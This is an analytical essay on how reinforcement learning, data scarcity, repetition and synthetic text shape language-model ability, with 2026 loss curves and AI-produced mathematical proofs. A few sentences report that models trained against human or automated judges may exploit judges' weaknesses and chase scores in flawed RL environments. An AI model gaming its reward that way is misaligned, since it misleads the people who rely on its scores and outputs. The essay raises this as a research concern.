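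Other work from 2026 attributes the conflicting results to where training starts and what the model forgets. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to a partly trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. It suggests that RL adds little when a model has already been trained on worked solutions to the same problems. This can't fully explain the findings of Yue and colleagues, because their maths experiments also applied RL directly to base models. In many of their comparisons, the base model overtook the RL-trained model only after more than 32 tries, which pass@32 would not show.

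*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that RL mostly improves performance on easy problems, because the model keeps relying on the features it learned in pretraining. Learning hard problems can extend what the model can solve, but it also makes the model forget easier ones. These gains raise pass@k when there is little to forget, as on tasks unlike the training problems.

### Familiar steps in new combinations

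Another way to look for something new is to compare the models token by token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) did this at the points where an RL-trained model and its base model disagreed most. The RL-trained model usually preferred a token that the base model had already given a reasonable probability. RL rarely promoted a token that had been very unlikely.

This is weaker support than it seems for the view that RL only selects, because a solution made entirely of plausible steps can still be practically impossible for the base model. Suppose a proof depends on 20 choices, and the base model makes each one correctly 20% of the time. It will get all 20 right about once in 100 trillion tries, which is far more than anyone could realistically sample. If RL raises the success rate of each choice to 95%, the model will complete the proof about 36% of the time, using only steps the base model could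 already produce.

The model couldn't learn this from the long proof, because it would never produce a correct attempt to reinforce. It would have to learn the choices from shorter problems and then combine them. The small transformers that Zhao and colleagues trained failed almost completely when familiar operations on strings of letters appeared in new combinations.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test with RL in 2025. They first taught a language model invented functions for changing strings, then used RL on problems that combined two of them. The model then solved combinations it had not practised, including longer ones. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same kind of problem did not have this effect. The ability also carried over to a number puzzle, but only when the model already knew the basic operations the puzzle required.

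This is probably the clearest evidence that RL can add something. The researchers invented the functions, so the model can't have learned the combinations from its pretraining data. But the functions were simple, and the model knew each one before RL began.

Studies of models' internal representations also suggest that RL builds on what a model has already learned. The study of primacy bias found that a model's representations hardly changed during RL. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL improved a model's behaviour by changing its outputs, without reshaping how it represented arithmetic errors. A model may therefore learn to do new things with representations it acquired from human text.

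### Equal loss, unequal ability

These experiments used small models and short training runs by the standards of a frontier developer. In December 2026, Kaplan published a comparison that included much larger ones. It sets OpenAI's own figures for pretraining loss beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), report these numbers:

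| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. For scale, the gap between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about a year and a half later, is 27 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own data but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

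RL is the most likely reason for most of the difference, since OpenAI describes its o-series models as the product of large-scale RL on chains of thought. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. AI Futures Project guesses in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that the training also included fine-tuning on high-quality data. The o-series models also write much longer chains of thought, which give them more computation for each question. They learned to use that computation well through RL, so it's hard to separate the effect of RL from the effect of the extra computation.

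The timing of progress also fits. Epoch AI finds that scores on its index began rising nearly twice as fast around the time reasoning models appeared and developers turned to RL. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. Anthropic may have started large-scale RL later, although others attribute its speed-up to the AI agents that were by then helping its researchers.

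The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows that a model's ability doesn't depend only on how well it has learned to predict human text. If it did, the two models should have scored about the same. Kaplan concludes that pretraining loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. The base model behind o3 might have solved the same problems in a few hundred tries, in which case RL mainly made it reliable. Checking this would require measuring pass@k for both models, but OpenAI hasn't released the base model. The comparison is also consistent with Pachocki's view that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with little sign of comparable RL, so better prediction helps too.

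People also write many of the problems used in RL and the answers that the checker uses. For example, the problems that Chen and colleagues used came from school maths competitions. RL adds a large number of attempts that no person wrote, each with a verdict on whether it worked.

### Why the checker matters

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. If every textbook used a clumsy method, a model that predicted textbooks perfectly would reproduce it. In reinforcement learning (RL) with an automatic checker, the model is rewarded for any solution that passes, even if nobody has written it before. Go programs trained with RL were rewarded for winning under the rules of the game, and they discovered strong moves that human experts had overlooked. The RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make a similar, more general case for learning from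 experience.

This works only as far as the check is reliable. A final answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong, and a program can pass every test but fail on an untested case. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. Training on a key like that would often reward a model for wrong answers.

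No program can reliably tell whether an essay is insightful, a diplomatic strategy is wise or a research question is worth asking. Developers can instead ask people to rate the answers, or train another model to predict the ratings. The reward then depends on what the judges like. A model can become better than any of its judges at writing such answers, since it's often easier to recognise a good essay than to write one. But it gets no reward for improvements the judges can't recognise, and it may learn to exploit their weaknesses. According to 机器之心's report on Kaplan's post, a flaw in one RL environment can encourage a model to chase scores, even when there are thousands of environments.

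Skills that a model learns through RL might carry over to tasks that a program can't check. Habits such as testing an assumption or going back after a mistake are useful in law and history as well as in algebra. Many open-ended tasks also have parts that a program can check, such as the calculations in a business plan. But training on problems with a single short answer might not teach a model how to handle problems without one.

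There is good evidence of transfer between similar tasks. Chen and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on one set of maths problems, and its score on a harder set rose from 28.5% to 39.6%. However, they attribute part of the gains from short RL training to following instructions and presenting answers in the expected form. There is less evidence of transfer outside maths. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* describes a way of combining RL with imitation that preserved a model's scores on other subjects, but this doesn't show that the model gained new abilities.

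Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify as it has in mathematics and programming. The index's jump from 127 to 149 can't show whether this is true, because the index is built from benchmarks, which leave out work that nobody knows how to score. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a base model in the same way, except that only one gets RL on maths and code. Experts could then compare the two models' essays and research plans without knowing which model wrote each one.

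## Data supply: how much human text is left and what can replace it

Developers' demand for text is growing much faster than the supply. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that each year the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold.

People who say AI is "running out of data" can mean different things. Some mean that developers will soon have used every public web page. Others mean that text worth learning from is scarce, even though the web has plenty of text. Still others mean that text leaves out things a model needs, in which case ten times as much text wouldn't help.

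### Counting the web

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate of how much public text exists, and they revised it in 2024. The revised version starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

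All of these inputs are uncertain. Google's index, for example, could contain anywhere from 100 billion to more than a trillion pages. When the researchers simulated the full range of inputs, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open datasets, has about 130 trillion tokens.

They also estimated the total from the number of people writing. Internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and the total across all years is about 3,100 trillion. This is an upper bound, because it includes social networks and other places that search engines mostly can't reach.

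Much of this text is useless for training. One study got its best results by keeping only 10% of the Common Crawl text it started with, so Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10% to 40% of web text is usable. But a model can train on the same text more than once, which they treat as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and repetition triples its value, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues announced the same central estimate with the revised *Will we run out of data?* (2024), and gave a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

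The effective stock therefore depends on training methods as well as the amount of text people have written. This is largely why the original forecast failed. In 2022 the researchers expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. They had assumed that books, scientific papers and similar sources made up about half of it, which led to an estimate of only 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such collections, and that repeating text in training did little harm. The revised forecast was 2028.

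### When the text would run out

Up to 2024, the largest training sets grew about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection of developers' future computing power. Their 80% interval for when the stock of human text will be used up runs from 2026 to 2032. The projected date is earlier if developers "overtrain" small models on extra text, which they often do because small models are cheaper to run. Moderate overtraining moves the date to 2027, and extreme overtraining moves it to 2025. Epoch AI, where most of these researchers worked, doesn't seem to have published a newer forecast.

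We can compare the forecast with the training sets that developers have since disclosed. The figures up to April 2025 come from Epoch AI, and the later ones come from the model reports *Kimi K2* (2025), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Released | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
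| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | over 32 trillion |

If training data had grown 2.4 times a year from Llama 3, it would have reached 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, the amount Qwen3 used, and 86 trillion a year later. All the 2026 models in the table used far fewer. Epoch AI does list 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but gives no basis for the figure. The figure for the smaller model released the same day is 23 trillion.

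Disclosed training sets have levelled off at about a tenth of the estimated stock of human text, instead of growing as forecast. If that continues, the stock will last well beyond 2028. But the plateau could also mean that developers have already used most of the text they consider good enough.

We know very little about the training sets of the leading closed models. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases of downloadable models. They found adequate information about the size of the training data for 37 of them, but about its mix of subjects for only three and its mix of languages for only two. The developers of the closed models GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra didn't even report the size.

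Progress wouldn't stop as soon as the stock ran out, because developers could keep training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could match the gains from up to a hundredfold increase in computing power under normal scaling before the gains level off.

Other sources of human text are less promising. Social networks and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but using private messages would seriously violate privacy, and all this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Developers could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

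### Good text is already scarce

Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) write in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* that high-quality text, rather than computing power, now limits pretraining. The best evidence for this is that developers commonly train on their best sources several times while leaving most of the web unused, which makes sense only if training on a good page again helps more than training on a bad page for the first time.

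The scarcity of good text is hard to estimate because there is no accepted measure of quality. In practice, text is good if training on it gives a better model, so quality depends on what the model is for. School textbooks, for example, may be excellent for teaching a model to answer science questions but nearly useless for teaching it slang.

The shortage also varies by language. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content. If the same share applies to the indexed web, it holds about 7 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering, compared with the 32 trillion tokens DeepSeek used in all languages. The Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

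### Reading the same text again

One pass through a training set is called an epoch. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating text, or adding computer code, could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text in a training set. They described the value of repetition with a formula:

effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))]

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of epochs, and R* sets how slowly repeats lose their value. If R* is 10, four epochs are worth 3.6 times the original text, ten epochs are worth 6.9 times, and no number of epochs is worth more than 11 times. Huang and colleagues fitted formulas of this kind to a model with 134 million parameters and found that four epochs were worth between 3.0 and 3.9 epochs of new text.

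*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best number of epochs depends mostly on the text's subject, and that for mathematics it rises with model size.

Kim and colleagues found that too much repetition makes a model worse, whereas in the formula it can only stop helping. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing power. After enough epochs the models began to memorise their training text, and their loss on new text rose. Making the models larger eventually had the same effect. Muennighoff's group had seen this too, but left most such runs out when fitting the formula.

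Kim and colleagues largely solved the problem by using weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training. A parameter stays large only if training on the data keeps increasing it, so what the model learned from quirks of individual documents tends to fade. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which helps because each model learns somewhat different patterns.

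They measured the benefit by asking how much more text the usual method would need to reach the same loss:

| Method | Equivalent increase in text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 times | Measured |
| Five such models, averaged | 3.75 times | Measured |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size | 5.17 times | Extrapolated |

The usual method already included repetition, so these gains come on top of it. Averaging takes a lot of compute because every model has to run for every token. But a single small model trained partly on text generated by eight models kept 83% of the benefit of averaging them.

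The largest of these experiments used 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/20,000 as many as DeepSeek-V4. Kim and colleagues fitted curves that suggest the gains would persist with more data, though they expect the curves to be noisy. Even if the full measured gain of 3.75 times carried over to that scale, demand growing 2.4 times a year would use it up in about a year and a half.

Changing the network can also reduce how much text it needs. Huang and colleagues fed the network's final representation of each token back into its input for the next token, which cut the amount of unique text needed by up to 47% at a given model size. However, a somewhat larger ordinary transformer did slightly better with the same text and computing power, so the method mainly suits developers who need to keep their models small.

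### How rare cases disappear

Models can produce text in practically unlimited amounts. Villalobos and colleagues cite a figure of 100 billion words a day for OpenAI's models in early 2024. The best-known objection to training on this text is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. When each model learns only from the output of the one before, rare cases disappear first, and the text gradually becomes more uniform and less realistic.

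Suppose people have written 1,000 sentences. A hundred of them each state a different rare fact, and the other 900 repeat a few common ones. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences. Each rare fact has a 0.1% chance of appearing in any given sentence, so the chance that it appears in none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The next model learns only from the new sentences, so it can't state a fact that they left out. Here is how many of the rare facts survive on average:

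| Generation | Rare facts left |
|---|---|
| Human text | 100 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 37 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 16 |

On average, a tenth of the sentences in every generation still state a rare fact, because the surviving rare facts appear more often. Someone who checked only the proportion of rare facts would not notice that some had disappeared.

The models in this example make no mistakes, so all of the loss comes from chance. Real models also make errors, which the next generation learns. Developers often set models to favour their most probable tokens, which removes rare cases even faster. Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect by fine-tuning a small language model on Wikipedia articles and then training each new generation on text generated by the previous one. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original articles, but only slightly worse when the researchers kept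 10% of the human text in every generation.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that the old text can be kept. If we keep the 1,000 human sentences and add each generation's output to them, all 100 rare facts stay in the training set. The effect of chance also stops building up, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total, down to one eleventh by the tenth generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved for a simple statistical model that the error then stays below a fixed limit, and they found the same pattern in small language models and image generators.

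The reply shows convincingly that a model need not collapse if its training set keeps growing, but it doesn't show that machine-written text is as useful as new human text. Kim and colleagues point out that the comparisons didn't use equal amounts of data or computing power.

Old web pages mostly stay online as new ones appear, so the web accumulates text more than it replaces it. Developers still try to keep machine-written pages out of their training data. DeepSeek's engineers filtered out mass-produced and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse. Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books*, describes a firm that offers AI companies printed books from before 2022 because they contain no AI-written text.

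### Rewriting human documents

Developers who avoid machine-written web pages still make their own synthetic text, usually by having a model rewrite human documents. The model might turn a web page into a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls such rewrites a standard ingredient of pretraining. Because each rewrite starts from human text, rare facts are more likely to survive than when a model writes without a source document.

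In their most informative experiment, Roberts and colleagues had only 5 billion tokens of educational web pages. They trained a model on these pages, had it rewrite them, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. For a 3-billion-parameter model, repeating only the original pages raised the loss after three epochs. At every model size they tried, the mixture gave a lower loss than the best run on the original pages alone.

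This process added no new facts, so the gain must come from the model learning more from the same pages. One possible reason is that a fact is easier to learn when it appears in several forms.

In another experiment, the rewrites came from an outside model that had trained on 11 trillion tokens. The best share of rewrites rose from under 10% to 32% as computing power increased. The new model predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the rewriter did, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training computation, so the rewriter's ability doesn't limit the new model's. The largest gains were in mathematics and code. The rewriter had trained on special collections of both, so its rewrites probably passed on some of what it had learned from that other human data.

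A rewriter can also leave out details or invent them. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) addresses this by training the rewriter with RL, rewarding rewrites that are faithful to the source and contain material the model being trained has not yet learned.

### Facts that appear only a few times

A model trained on trillions of tokens can still do badly on questions about a subject that few people write about. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. The language model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. They also retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, and its accuracy on those questions fell. This suggests that having fewer documents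 itself lowers accuracy, beyond any effect of rare facts making harder questions.

On these figures, each tenfold increase in documents adds about ten percentage points. Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 for models that connect images with text. Each time a concept's frequency in the data was multiplied by a given factor, accuracy on it rose by roughly the same amount. This makes it hard to improve accuracy on rare subjects, such as a village library, because people won't write enough new text about them.

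Frequency may also help explain why some collections of text produce better models than others. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models with 3.36 billion parameters, each trained on 60 billion tokens from a different collection. The model trained on educational web pages scored 73.65% on a set of school science questions, while the one trained on C4, a more general collection, scored 60.77%. Both collections contained nearly every word in the test, but the words were more typical of the educational pages. The collections differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence about frequency.

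Retrieval finds a relevant document and puts it in the prompt, so a single page can be enough for a model to answer a question. Kandpal and colleagues found that this made accuracy much less dependent on how often a fact appeared in pretraining. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o correctly answered 38% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while a version with web search answered 90%. GPT-4.5, a larger model, got 63% without searching, so better pretraining also helps, but less than search does.

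Retrieval works only if somebody has written the relevant page and the model can find it and assess its reliability. It also helps more with isolated facts than with skills. A model can get a town's population from a single page, but one page of grammar won't make it fluent in a language that hardly appears in its training data.

### What no amount of text contains

Even a complete archive of human writing would have gaps. People often leave out the steps that led them to a conclusion, and they seldom publish their failed attempts. Much practical skill, such as judging by touch whether dough is ready, has never been written down in detail. Estimates of the stock of text don't measure these gaps, because they count tokens regardless of content.

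Some of the missing data is easy to produce in mathematics and programming, where a model can write attempts and a checker can mark them, as in the RL experiments described earlier. Villalobos and colleagues give the example of AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems and was trained entirely on synthetic data. They are less sure that synthetic data will work for ordinary language, where answers are harder to check.

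Other data has to come from observations or experiments. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from such data to go beyond what people know about the physical world. For example, a model may be able to estimate the unmeasured melting point of a new compound from similar compounds, but someone still has to make the compound and heat it to find out whether the estimate is right.

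## Frontier records: falling loss, new proofs and failures at open-ended work

The best models became much better at predicting text in 2026, even though good human text may be getting scarce. They also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But their work was often unsatisfactory when researchers asked them to plan a study or design a chart.

### The loss on OpenAI's code

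In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra is also at about 0.76.

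The figures are in nats per token. Here they are in more familiar terms:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

These gains are small per token but multiply over a long passage. Across 100 tokens, or several lines of code, the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra adds up to 15 nats, so Astra gives the actual passage a probability about three million (e¹⁵) times higher than GPT-4 does.

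Nearly all of this improvement came in 2026. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken nearly seven years. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model with an even lower loss.

Thirteen models are not many for fitting two lines and the point where they meet. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says the new rate is four to ten times the old one, depending on the fitting method, which is a large change even at the low end.

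Pachocki uses the loss as a rough guide to what models will be able to do, and expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach that range about half a year after GPT-6.2 Astra. But nobody knew beforehand what models would be able to do at a loss of 0.76. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. GPT-4.5 and the much newer GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, so quite different models can have nearly the same loss.

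### What one company's code can show

A fixed sample makes the comparison fairer, since a model can't improve its score by getting easier text. Private code is also less likely than a public web page to have entered the training data by accident. But the sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

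A change in how models divide text into tokens can distort the curve too. Suppose a file of 1,000 tokens has a total loss of 910 nats, or 0.91 per token. A new vocabulary with longer tokens divides the same file into 900. If the new model predicts the file exactly as well as the old one, its loss per token will be 1.01, which looks worse. OpenAI changed its vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, the new vocabulary could account for some of the flat stretch before 2026. It wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the vocabulary again.

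The sample also contains only OpenAI's code. A model trained on other parts of that code would know its function names and coding conventions, so it would predict the held-out part better without being better at anything else. If newer models trained on more of that code, familiarity would explain some of the fall in loss. The curve is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's models are getting better at predicting code, but much weaker evidence that they are getting better at predicting prose, and it doesn't directly show whether they can judge a business plan.

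The loss can't fall below the entropy rate of the code, which nobody knows for this sample. If that rate were 0.5 nats per token, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 37% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.7, the same fall would have removed 71%, and the loss would have to level off very soon. Pachocki expects the loss to reach 0.68, which would require an entropy rate below that.

### Why the fall got faster

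AI may now be speeding up AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, contribute code faster and run more experiments. Better experiments could lead to better training methods, which would lower the loss.

A study of a different company offers some outside evidence for this. The evaluation organisation METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of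 the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from starting large-scale RL later than OpenAI, not from AI assistance. If RL and AI assistance had each doubled the pace of progress, one of the two companies should now be improving four times as fast as before, but each has doubled its pace only once. This is a reasonable objection, although two smaller effects could also add up to one doubling.

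A more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's loss curve is that delayed work arrived at once. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. The loss began to fall faster at almost exactly that time. OpenAI had also gained computing power during those two years that it had not yet used for pretraining. It had time to use that power in another, larger run, because the largest training runs take perhaps three or four months and five or six months separated Spud from the training behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

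The timing supports this account. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46%. The research behind a model released in the spring must have been done earlier, with even weaker agents. AI help could explain why the loss kept falling quickly later in the year, but it doesn't explain well why the loss began falling faster in February.

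Anthropic's curve also fits the explanation that OpenAI had a backlog. METR finds that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A backlog at OpenAI would produce a sharp change only there, whereas we might expect a clear change at both companies if AI assistance were the main cause. Techkoll notes that the two companies measured loss on different data, so the levels aren't comparable.

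We can't easily tell how much of the fall came from computing power alone, and Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to web text gives a rough estimate, though it may not apply well to code. With the same methods, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 20 times as much computation if the floor is 0.5 nats, and about 3,500 times as much if it is 0.7. More chips could plausibly supply most of a 20-fold increase, but hardly a 3,500-fold one.

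Training methods have improved a great deal. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Smaller developers have also made large gains. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI start-up Magic, describes a base model that matched DeepSeek-V4 Pro's with about a fiftieth of the computation and cost about half a million dollars. Another Magic model, which cost about $4 million, predicted text better than any open base model. A company that had neglected pretraining for two years could probably have gained a lot just by adopting such methods.

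I suspect the delayed work explains most of the change in early 2026, with AI assistance contributing more as the year went on. We should be able to tell the two apart in 2027, because the fall should slow once the backlog runs out, but continue or speed up if improving assistants are driving it.

### Loss and ability out of step

METR found no jump in what the models can do to match their apparent sudden improvement at prediction, either in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in a similar index of its own. According to Techkoll, METR suggests this is because models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write before answering. OpenAI's models improved greatly at this between 2023 and 2025, while their loss hardly changed. In 2026 the loss improved instead, so overall ability may have kept rising at about the same rate for a different reason.

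This fits what we know about RL, including the large gap in ability between GPT-4o and o3 despite their almost equal loss. It also fits a remark in Pachocki's essay that a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity. The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token directly, but doesn't measure how well it would use an hour to think.

But the missing jump is only limited evidence, because the units of a capability index depend on how its designers combine the benchmarks. A gain of ten points at one level need not represent the same improvement as ten points at another, so the same progress can appear as a bend on one scale and a straight line on another.

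The mismatch matters in practice because Pachocki wants developers to use loss in setting common safety limits. A developer would not go past an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes two. Developers would have a reason to get more out of RL, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Both objections assume that a model's ability can grow a lot while its loss stays the same.

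### Proofs nobody had written

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives an overview. OpenAI had given its model 4,000 problems. The model completely solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. Most of the results were general proofs. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by trying a huge number of cases.

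The most important of them concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. These zeros lie in a strip of complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. The model proved, in 199 pages, that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

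A standard formula predicts how many primes there are below a number x, and the new result limits its error to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10⁸⁰, the formula is off by at most about 10⁷⁰, out of about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes. In November, a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, again found with AI, reduced this limit to about 10⁴⁰.

Another of the October results settles a question about polynomial equations such as y² = x³ − 2, which has a solution in whole numbers, x = 3 and y = 5, and others in fractions, such as x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They could not extend this result to fractions because nobody knew a suitable formula for picking out the whole numbers among the fractions. The model's 62-page proof extends the result without needing such a formula.

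On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The statement can be explained with two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each has 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) terms when written out in full. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand multiplications. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent eventually exceeds any fixed power of the table's size.

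No experiment could have established this, because it covers every possible method of calculation, including ones nobody has thought of. Experiments also couldn't have established a result from December, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed spaces that can be matched continuously to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. It then had to show that they can't be matched smoothly, which again meant ruling out infinitely many possibilities.

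### What the proof checker contributes

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the zeta result and the main four-dimensional result all have versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules, no matter how often anyone has taken a similar step before. Systems built on learned patterns can therefore now produce explicit inference in the strict sense.

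A sceptic could still argue that the model only makes guesses and the checker does the reasoning. A checker can make up for an unreliable model. Suppose a proof consists of 100 lemmas, or smaller results, and the model proves each one correctly on 30% of its tries. Its chance of getting the whole proof right in one go is about 1 in 10⁵². With a checker to identify the correct tries, and up to 20 tries per lemma, the model will complete the proof about 92% of the time.

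Even in this example, the model contributes a lot. A program that wrote random symbols would almost never produce a valid lemma, so checking its output would be useless. Someone also has to choose the 100 lemmas, because Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not whether it is useful.

The October results are also evidence that the model can often produce correct proofs without a checker. Only 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Even if all 17 were among the roughly 216 results without a complete Lean proof, they would make up only about 8% of that group. The other proofs may contain undiscovered mistakes, but a system that only guessed would do far worse.

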